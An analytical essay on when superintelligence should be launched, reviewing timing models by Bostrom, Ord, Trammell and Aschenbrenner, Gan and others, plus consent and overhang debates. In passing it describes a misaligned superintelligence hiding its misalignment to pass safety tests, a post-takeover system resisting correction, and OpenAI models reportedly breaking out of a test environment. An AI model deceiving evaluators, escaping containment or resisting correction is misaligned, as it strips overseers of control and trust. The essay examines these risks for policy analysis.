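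The opposing view is that replacing humanity without its consent is wrong however good the replacement might be. This view needs little defence when the replacement is violent. A couple can't kill their neighbour to get a bigger house, even if they would raise brilliant children in it. So someone can think AI systems would be wonderful heirs and still think nobody has the right to impose them.

Gradual replacement is much harder to judge. Suppose people hand over more and more work to AI, have fewer children by choice, and die out peacefully after several centuries. People don't normally need the rest of humanity's permission to have small families, so defenders of the consent view have to explain whose rights this violates and what would count as humanity's consent. Requiring unanimity would give every person a veto, while requiring only a bare majority could let about four billion people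 give up the future of the other four billion. The people with the most at stake may be those not yet born, who can't be asked.

Consent still matters despite these difficulties. Even if nobody can say exactly how much consent would be enough, a handful of companies competing to build a successor species without asking anyone clearly have too little.

### Stable futures and good ones

Selection still matters for planning because it limits which futures can last. Someone who wants a world of small farms and long holidays has to explain why the farms wouldn't lose their land to a neighbour who works all year. Without a good answer, they need a defence or an enforceable agreement, or should consider a less ambitious goal.

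How far to compromise depends on what the planner values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one society would be worth 100 points a year but would collapse after 50 years, while a less pleasant one would be worth 60 points a year and last for a thousand. The first adds up to 5,000 points and the second to 60,000, which is a strong case for the second. But if the planner thinks a world of machines that feel nothing and care only about growth is worth zero points a year, its total would be zero even if it lasted a billion years.

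## Does delay raise or lower the total risk to humanity?

Someone who counts future people as much as those alive today has to think about very long periods of time. For them, the choice between speeding up AI and delaying it depends on which gives humanity the better chance of a long future, not on whether growth-optimised systems win.

### What a year of delay costs

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many fewer people would ever live if humanity delayed settling space. He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars, and that ten billion people could live around an average one. If each person lived for a century, each century of delay would mean 10^23 fewer lives, or about 30 trillion fewer for each second. The figure would be far larger if minds could run on computers.

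Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make an overwhelming case for speed. If a civilisation could last a billion years, it would lose one part in 100 million of its future by starting ten years late, but all of it by going extinct. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. Waiting also puts some galaxies out of reach as the universe expands, but we lose only about one part in five billion of the reachable region each year.

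This arithmetic assumes that if humanity survives its present dangers, it will last a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, in a paper that Harris (2023) summarises in *Summary*. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years. A one-percentage-point gain in safety would then be worth ten years of delay instead of ten million. So Bostrom's conclusion depends on the assumption that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will eventually end.

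### Does faster progress bring the end forward?

The philosopher Toby Ord asks in "On the Value of Advancing Progress" (2024) whether it would be good if all of humanity's future progress happened one year sooner. He argues that the answer depends on whether humanity would also end a year sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year at today's level of progress is worth 1 point and a year at the end of humanity's history will be worth 100. If an asteroid ends that history on a fixed date, moving progress forward by a year lets humanity skip a year worth 1 and gain a year worth 100 before the asteroid hits. But if a future invention ends it, humanity also reaches that invention a year sooner, so it lives through the same history minus one of today's years and loses 1 point.

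The same speed-up is therefore worth either 99 points or minus 1. Ord argues that we know too little about how progress and extinction are connected to say which, and this undermines the case for advancing progress in general. He suggests thinking more about where humanity is going than how soon it gets there.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's distinction between state risk and transition risk helps answer Ord's question. State risk builds up with each year that humanity spends in a dangerous condition, such as a world with nuclear weapons, where every year brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from moving to a new technology, however long the move takes. The standard example is launching the first superintelligence.

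Delay always adds state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, but it can reduce transition risk, the danger of the move to advanced AI itself, if people use the time to prepare. A hiker on a path under falling rocks faces state risk and should hurry, because every minute there adds danger. Crossing a rickety bridge is a transition risk, which the hiker can't reduce by running but might reduce a lot by stopping to repair the bridge.

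AI brings both kinds of danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan points out that a model already in use can act against its developers' intentions, and has more chances to do so the longer they run it. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the danger of each step unchanged unless safety research improves in the meantime. A pause stops the steps, but the models already in use stay dangerous, so a pause that starts after dangerous systems have spread gives much less protection.

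### The basic timing rule

Suppose developers could launch a superintelligence whenever they liked. If they launch it t years from now, the chance that the launch causes an existential catastrophe is:

p(t) = p0 × e^(−st)

Here p0 is the risk of launching today, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Until the launch, humanity also faces a background risk of h a year from everything else. A successful launch is assumed to end that background risk for good. The chance of a long future is then:

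(1 − p) × e^(−ht)

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of s × p a year. It also gives background risk more time to destroy a future that the launch would have secured, which costs h × (1 − p) a year. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

s × p = h × (1 − p), so p = h ÷ (s + h)

Gan traces this condition to a 2021 paper by Binder and to a 2026 paper by Bostrom, who applies it to people already alive.

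The table uses a launch risk that starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Launching immediately would give a 90 percent chance of a long future in every row.

| Background risk per year | Launch when the risk falls to | Years of waiting | Chance of a long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 58 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 23 | 96.7% |
| 0.3% | 2.9% | 12 | 93.6% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1 | 90.0% |

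Two people who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree by decades about when to launch it, because they disagree about the background risk. Misjudging that risk in either direction lowers humanity's chance of a long future. If the background risk is really 1 percent and humanity waits 23 years, that chance falls to 79 percent. If the background risk is really 0.1 percent and humanity waits only one year, the chance is about 91 percent, when it could have been nearly 97 percent.

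The best wait also depends on the starting launch risk and the speed of safety progress. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 17 years even with a background risk of 1 percent. With a background risk of 0.1 percent and a launch risk that starts at 10 percent, the best wait is about 8 years if safety work cuts the launch risk by 50 percent a year, because most of that risk is soon gone. But if safety work cuts it by less than 0.9 percent a year, developers should launch at once, because each year of waiting adds more background risk than it removes in launch risk. A pessimist about safety research may therefore agree with an accelerationist that developers should launch at once, at least if the pessimist thinks that someone has to launch eventually.

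The rule also explains why governments might launch too early. A government that fears its own destruction might put its background risk at 1 percent a year when the risk to humanity is only 0.1 percent. It would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until the launch risk fell to 1 percent.

### How large is the background risk?

Ord's best-known estimate is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over a century, which the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) repeats. That total can't serve as the background risk in the timing rule because it includes the risk from AI.

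*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) breaks down Ord's estimates by cause. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000, and natural pandemics have about the same chance. Together, these risks come to about 0.003 percent a year, as shown in the first row of the table. The figures are low partly because they leave out disasters from which humanity could recover.

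McAleese compared this with his own guess that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If state risk were the only other danger, he argued, humanity could wait a thousand years.

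The best case for hurrying is that a well-aligned superintelligence, if built first, might help humanity survive all the dangers from other technologies that people haven't built yet. Ord put the existential risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human causes and 1 in 50 from other human causes. Together these come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI.

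Suppose a new biological technology has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 10 percent chance. If the biological technology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of survival is 85.5 percent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the chance is 90 percent. But if developers have to rush to build superintelligence first, and this raises the risk from AI to 15 percent, the chance falls to 85 percent, slightly lower than if the biological technology had come first. McAleese makes this objection to reordering, and he thinks the overall answer is uncertain because the other technologies might be as dangerous as AI.

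McAleese's own numbers support delay more strongly than that conclusion suggests. The best timing depends on how much each risk changes in a year. Spread evenly over a century, the 8 percent risk from other dangers is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while he guesses that a year of alignment research removes a whole point of AI risk. Delay would stop being worthwhile only if safety research were less than a tenth as productive as he thought, or if the other dangers were concentrated in the next few years. For instance, if weaker AI systems soon make it easy to engineer a pandemic, the risk from other dangers during a delay could be far above the century's average.

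These estimates are far from measurements, because humanity has never gone extinct and nobody can check how often people who predict a 1 in 30 chance of it are right. The best evidence concerns natural disasters. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites research that puts the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the survival of other mammal species and the long record of natural catastrophes. No comparable record exists for engineered viruses. A threefold error in either direction would move the best launch date in the table's second row by about 11 or 12 years.

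The rule also applies only to background risks that superintelligence would remove, because other risks give no reason to hurry. If an aligned system prevented pandemics but not a catastrophic war between rival states, the risk of that war would remain after launch, so launching early would not reduce it.

### A model in which growth makes people safer

In the timing rule, background risk stays the same while people wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what happens if technology and wealth change that risk. Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm. They have revised their paper several times, most recently in 2026.

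They begin with a world that has only state risk, in which the yearly danger depends on the level of technology. Each level adds some risk:

risk added by a level = yearly risk at that level × years spent there

Adding up the risk from every year gives the cumulative risk, X, and humanity's chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Suppose a period of history has a yearly risk of 0.2 percent and lasts 50 years. It adds 0.1 to X, and humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving it. If technology moves twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 95 percent. Faster progress may raise the yearly risk sooner, which looks alarming at the time, but it lowers the total.

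If the yearly risk never falls far enough, the total risk X is infinite and humanity is doomed at any ordinary speed, so a temporary acceleration can't make its prospects worse. Permanent stagnation would also be fatal, since at a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving for 5,000 years is less than 1 percent. Even returning to the safer world of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

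That leaves the question of why the danger should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer it by adding a government that can give up some consumption for safety. In their main example:

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety, and x is the share of this that they actually consume. A larger α means new technology is more dangerous, and a larger β means giving up consumption reduces the danger more. β is assumed to be larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption steady and spent all its new wealth on safety would become safer.

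At first people are poor, so extra consumption matters a lot to them, and they accept new dangers. As they get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they give up more for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for pollution. In their model, humanity can survive forever only if doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar to them. The economic estimates they cite suggest that it does.

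Growth then gets people through each dangerous period faster and brings forward the time when they are rich enough to insist on safety. The prospect of a better future also makes it worth spending more today to protect that future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets the present risk at 0.1 percent a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now. In the long run it falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. In this simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. They picked some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

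### When faster growth raises the risk

The result can reverse if the danger comes from developing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time a given advance takes but multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, just as it doesn't matter how quickly someone plays a fixed number of rounds of Russian roulette. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. This could happen if laboratories ran many risky experiments at once and had less time to learn from each one. With any positive ζ, stopping completely is safest, because humanity never takes the later steps.

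A good government can reduce this effect. With the simulation's other values unchanged, a brief acceleration after safety spending has begun raises transition risk only if ζ is above 5. But that result relies on safety measures that cost the same however many experiments they cover. Testing sewage for new viruses is one such measure, since the same tests catch a leak from any laboratory, but protective equipment is not, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the benefit, and say that acceleration might well raise risk in other plausible models.

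Acceleration can also be dangerous when safety improves no faster as technology speeds up. In one example, the yearly risk equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2), with t in years. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving. Alignment may be like this if researchers need years to understand each new kind of system and companies won't wait for them.

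The result also depends on the government making good decisions, and real governments may not. If two rivals each fear that the other will get a dangerous technology first, getting richer may only let both spend more on building it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also warn that the result doesn't support opposition to regulation, and mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of such opposition. In their model, growth makes people safer mainly because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

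A commenter on the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and humanity would have to pass through a period of very high risk, a "risk mountain", to reach safety. Permanent stagnation would still end in catastrophe eventually, but a temporary halt might not. Suppose the risk today is 0.01 percent a year and the dangerous period has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting 200 years would carry a total risk of about 2 percent. If people used that time to prepare and cut the risk of the dangerous period to 40 percent, humanity's chance of reaching safety would rise from 50 percent to about 59 percent.

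A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". The business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) goes too far in inferring from this that caution should mean steering and not braking. According to a passage that 2PM itself quotes, the safest growth rate can be finite, because at some point the extra transition risk outweighs the reduction in state risk. Unless we know the safest rate, we can't use the model to determine whether half of AI's present speed would be too slow.

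The benefit of speed in the 2024 simulation is also small. If all technology suddenly jumped ahead ten years, humanity's chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. That gain would vanish if the jump made the launch of superintelligence just over one percentage point more likely to end in catastrophe. In the timing example, ten years of preparation cut the launch risk by about 6 points, from 10 percent to under 4. An accelerationist can reply that a jump in all technology would include safety research, so developers would be just as well prepared when they launched. This reply holds only if safety research depends on better technology and not on how many years people can spend on it.

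## How much risk is worth taking for the people alive now?

Calculations about humanity's long future give enormous weight to people who don't exist yet. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, not because trillions more would never be born. Delaying AI also looks far more harmful, since many of the people the delay is meant to protect would die of other causes while they waited.

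Andreessen made this argument as a slogan about lives lost to deceleration, and Bostrom (2026) works it out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play roulette stay healthy, while everyone alive today is going to die.

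About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. Even if superintelligence could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance if the delay cut the extinction risk at launch by more than about three-quarters of a point. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research cuts the risk by one point, which is slightly above that threshold.

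### Where 97 percent comes from

Bostrom's first model compares launching now with never launching. Suppose a person has the same chance of dying, m, every year. That person can expect to live 1/m more years, and if each year is worth q, those years are worth q/m. Write 0 for life today, 1 for life after a successful launch, and x for the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching is better for people alive now if:

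(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0, so x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. He assumes that a superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If life is no better than now, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If life is twice as good, it is 98.6 percent.

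If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Under the formula, a nearly one-in-three chance of killing everyone would still be worth taking for 20 more years each if all went well, because the formula is based only on average years of life.

### Choosing the date

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets safety work reduce the launch risk by a fixed fraction each year, which gives the basic timing rule again with one important change. The danger of waiting is now each person's own chance of dying, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and not humanity's chance of destroying itself, which may be 0.1 percent or less. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

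p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + s)

If safety progress cuts the risk from launching AI by 10 percent a year, people alive now should launch when it has fallen to about 19 percent. Someone who cared only about humanity's long future, and faced a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, would wait until it had fallen to about 1 percent.

As in the basic rule, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a risk of 95 percent.

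Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. This table, calculated from his formulas, shows the best wait, in years, when safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 | 11.3 | 15.8 |
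| Life after launch twice as good | 0 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 | 8.4 | 12.5 |

Discounting delays the launch because centuries of extra life now count for less, while dying soon still counts almost in full.

The better life would be after launch, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. If life became ten times as good, the best wait in the middle column would be 4.1 years. Even an infinitely good life would only reduce it to 3.6 years, because anyone the launch killed would get none of the benefit. When the improvement is this large, discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

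The date moves back again if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Few people with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between living 80 more years and dying at once, which suggests that they value the second 40 years less than the first. Bostrom takes a moderate rate of decline from research in health economics.

The constant death rate in Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during the wait. A rate of 2.5 percent a year implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as actually occur. The real number is lower because most people with 40 years left to live are unlikely to die soon. With the real rate of about 0.76 percent, the 9.4-year wait becomes about 20 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but a more realistic model would still give a noticeably longer wait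 than Bostrom's.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have built AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he doesn't separate sharply from superintelligence), followed by a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it does, they can probe the real system, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities to speed up their own work.

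In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before the system exists. Afterwards it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for some weeks or months, then 25 percent for about a year, 5 or 10 percent for several years, and 2 percent from then on. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, waiting a little longer is worthwhile at the 70 percent rate if the risk is above 3 percent, at the 25 percent rate if it is above 12 percent, and at the 5 percent rate if it is above 37 percent.

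Suppose the system has a 50 percent risk when it first becomes available, the fastest stage lasts four months and the next lasts a year. The risk falls to about 33 percent by the end of the first stage and 25 percent by the end of the second. Waiting longer would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay, so the best pause is 16 months. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is about ten months.

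This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before putting it into full use. In some scenarios he would even speed up the earlier stage, because a year of studying the real system reduces the risk more than a year of preparing for it. In one case where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

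The two halves of the slogan depend on each other. If rivals would force a company to launch its system as soon as it worked, hurrying would give up years of slow safety progress without gaining the burst of fast progress. The slogan also assumes that this burst would happen, which requires the system to stay where researchers put it. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, well before anyone claimed to have superintelligence.

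Bostrom's last model separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. The developers start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, they test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The first cut lowers their average estimate to 40 percent. If the system then passes its first test, the estimate falls to 24 percent, and if it fails, the estimate rises to 64 percent. The developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance.

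The tests help only if dangerous systems fail them. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment, and he points to growing evidence that present systems are starting to develop the awareness needed to do this. If such a system passed every test, its developers would become more confident and launch it sooner.

### How a pause could backfire

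Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should impose his ideal pause, and he lists many ways a real one could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. A government might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause, or let a temporary measure become a permanent ban. Unused chips and methods could also pile up and make progress jump when the pause ended.

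He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead. This needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, which may be too short for even the 16-month pause in the example above. For longer pauses, he sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

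The list is a useful warning, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms and doesn't include them in his models. Some of the harms are mainly reasons to avoid early or open-ended pauses. For example, the worry about permanent bans is a weak objection to a company stopping for six months to test a finished system.

### When the prize is wealth

Economists who ask a similar question often measure the benefit in consumption. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones considers how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer.

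For example, suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, running it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and growth stops when people switch it off. One more year permanently raises consumption by 10 percent but risks 1 percent of everything the future is worth. People should therefore switch it off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today.

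Economists use a number, θ, to describe how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. In the example, people should run the AI for 40 years if θ is 1, accepting a total extinction risk of 33 percent, but for only about four and a half years if θ is 2, with a total risk of about 4 percent. They get richer at the same speed in both cases, but when θ is 2, more consumption soon adds too little to their lives to justify the risk of losing them.

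Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for the growth that might follow if AI took over all the important decisions. They expect growth of 1.75 percent a year if people stay in charge. After a takeover, output might grow as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year.

Their formula for welfare has no ceiling if θ is 1 or less, so enough growth can justify almost any gamble. If θ is above 1, as they think most of the evidence suggests, even limitless wealth has only a finite value. Suppose that people now consume ten times what they need to survive, that the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, and that growth after a takeover is 25 percent. Their formula then gives these limits for a single, immediate extinction risk:

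| θ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 5% |

Growiec and Prettner also allow for danger that appears later. A system could have good goals at the takeover and then resist correction when circumstances change or people discover a mistake. They calculate the chance of doom as:

p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

The four probabilities are that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it can't be corrected later. If each is 50 percent, the overall risk is 19 percent. But a planner deciding whether to allow a takeover should consider the risk if a takeover happens, which is 75 percent. Even the planner with θ of 1 would only just accept that risk.

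They conclude that the planner would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk, and might give up the technology if the risk couldn't be removed. They also warn that the politicians and executives who actually decide may be much more willing to take risks than the average person.

The disagreement with Bostrom is mostly about what people stand to gain from AI. The welfare formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* counts higher consumption but not longer individual lives, and people who are already rich may gain much less from more consumption than from more healthy years. Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. So the person-affecting case for speed depends on medical progress, and someone who expects AI to make people rich without making them live much longer should accept only a small risk.

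### Does Bostrom endorse the conclusion?

Much of the result depends on leaving out future people. Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. He postponed the analysis that includes future generations and said he might never write it.

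Häggström calls the disclaimer a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless-sounding advice and then disown it, and he worries about what policymakers will do with the paper. His complaint about presentation is partly fair. Bostrom names the person-affecting stance in the abstract, but he also states there, without qualification, that superintelligence isn't like Russian roulette. The exercise is still useful because accelerationists already cite the people who are dying now, and it helps to know how much risk that argument can justify.

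Critics also objected that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning. If people in 1900 had been offered a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of immediate extinction, they should have accepted according to the first model, which would have given no weight to anyone born since. A defender can reply that those people wouldn't have wronged anyone, since people who never exist can't complain. Anyone who finds that reply hard to accept probably gives future people some weight.

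### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, though not unanimity.

Bostrom has answered a similar criticism by saying that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the risks. That's a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result. The surgery comparison also fails here, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation doesn't expose other patients to its risks.

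One critic compared the 97 percent threshold with a plan to kill 97 percent of people at random and give the rest 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as in the AI gamble, and almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. But the plan leaves survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble on extinction is worse. Bostrom answered that his threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead. This second point would be a better defense for a bystander than for a developer who chooses to launch.

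### The old, the young and the 1,400 years

People of different ages should want different launch dates. In the simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Launching on the older person's date would cut the younger person's life expectancy from about 996 years to 720, and launching on the younger person's date would cut the older person's from about 701 to 348.

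Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about 70 would disagree, since the old have already had their share and the young have not. He replies that extra years look unappealing now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to change. Even today, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

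Other critics called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary and suggested that a million would have made every answer "launch now". But in the timing model, with the same 50 percent starting risk, even an endless life shortens the average person's best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Lowering the figure has a much larger effect. If successful AI gave people 60 more years of life instead of their present 40, the best wait would be 19.5 years.

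The models also assume that everyone receives the treatment and that immediate death is the worst possible outcome of a launch. But a few owners might keep the benefits for themselves, and a badly aligned system might leave people alive in conditions worse than death. Both possibilities lower the acceptable risk.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which ageing-related decline is about to slow by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI at less personal risk than they now face in ten. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, as one critic complained, so his main tables are little help in deciding whether governments should fund research on ageing before taking the risk of building superintelligence. He has agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving bodies for later revival, would make a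 later launch of superintelligence better for people alive now.

### What do living people want?

Even someone who counts only existing people has to decide whether to count what those people care about. Häggström thinks most people would be appalled by the idea of accepting a serious chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue after they are gone. A count of healthy years leaves these wishes out.

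Bostrom does consider people's concern for others alive today. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want to hurry to save their grandparents, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out in this way, because almost nobody has the opposite wish. In discussion, he agreed that existing people have such preferences but doubted that they carry much weight. He pointed out that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on distant generations.

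Even a mild wish for humanity to survive could lead people to wait much longer. In the simplest timing model, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best date for the average person is 9.4 years away, when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. That date gives a life expectancy of about 910 years. If people would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 20 years, until the risk was about 6 percent, and still expect to live for more than 800.

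## Can faster development make AI safer?

The timing models assume that waiting makes a launch less dangerous because safety researchers use the extra time. Many accelerationists dispute this. Some argue that a pause only makes later progress more abrupt, and others argue that researchers can't learn to control powerful AI until they have some to study. If they are right, even someone who cares only about safety should want faster development.

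### Chips that pile up

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or methods that could make progress jump when a pause ends. In early 2023 OpenAI used the idea as a reason to build AGI soon. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one because people can adjust along the way. The text, which a forum reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, describes the "safest quadrant" as AGI arriving early and progressing slowly afterwards, partly because an early arrival leaves "less of a compute overhang" (compute is the computing power used to train and run AI).

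Later that year, *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) used the idea to argue against a pause. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years, so AI would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

Developers' own stocks of compute grow faster than that because they also buy more chips every year. Gan models a company whose compute doubles every six months and therefore quadruples during a one-year pause. He assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the company resumes at twice its earlier speed.

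In Gan's scenario, a company with AI that can automate software engineering needs 18 months at full speed to build AI that beats top human experts at everything. If it pauses for a year at the start and then uses all its new chips, the work takes about 11 months, so the pause delays the finish by only about five months. The second half of the capability gain, where Gan puts three-quarters of the danger, takes about two months instead of three.

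Even so, the paused company never gets ahead of where it would have been without the pause, since it would have had the same chips either way. The overhang cancels part of the delay and speeds up the last steps, but it doesn't make the danger arrive any sooner than it would have otherwise.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner left open whether faster steps are more dangerous. Gan assumes that each step carries the same risk at any speed. On that assumption, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company later spends less time running dangerous models. A pause that begins after about 13 months raises the chance, because the company is already using a dangerous model while it waits. If fast steps are much riskier than slow ones, an early pause could also do harm.

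### How much would pile up?

The fourfold figure assumes that companies keep buying chips at the old rate during the pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) put the growth of OpenAI's stock of chips at about 2.2 times a year. This table, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows how much the growth rate matters for a one-year pause. It assumes that compute resumes doubling every six months after the pause.

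| Chips during the pause | Compute at the end | Time from restart to finish | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every six months | 4 times as much | 11 months | 5 months |
| Grow at the rate of OpenAI's stock | 2.2 times as much | 14 months | 8 months |
| Stop growing | No change | 18 months | 12 months |

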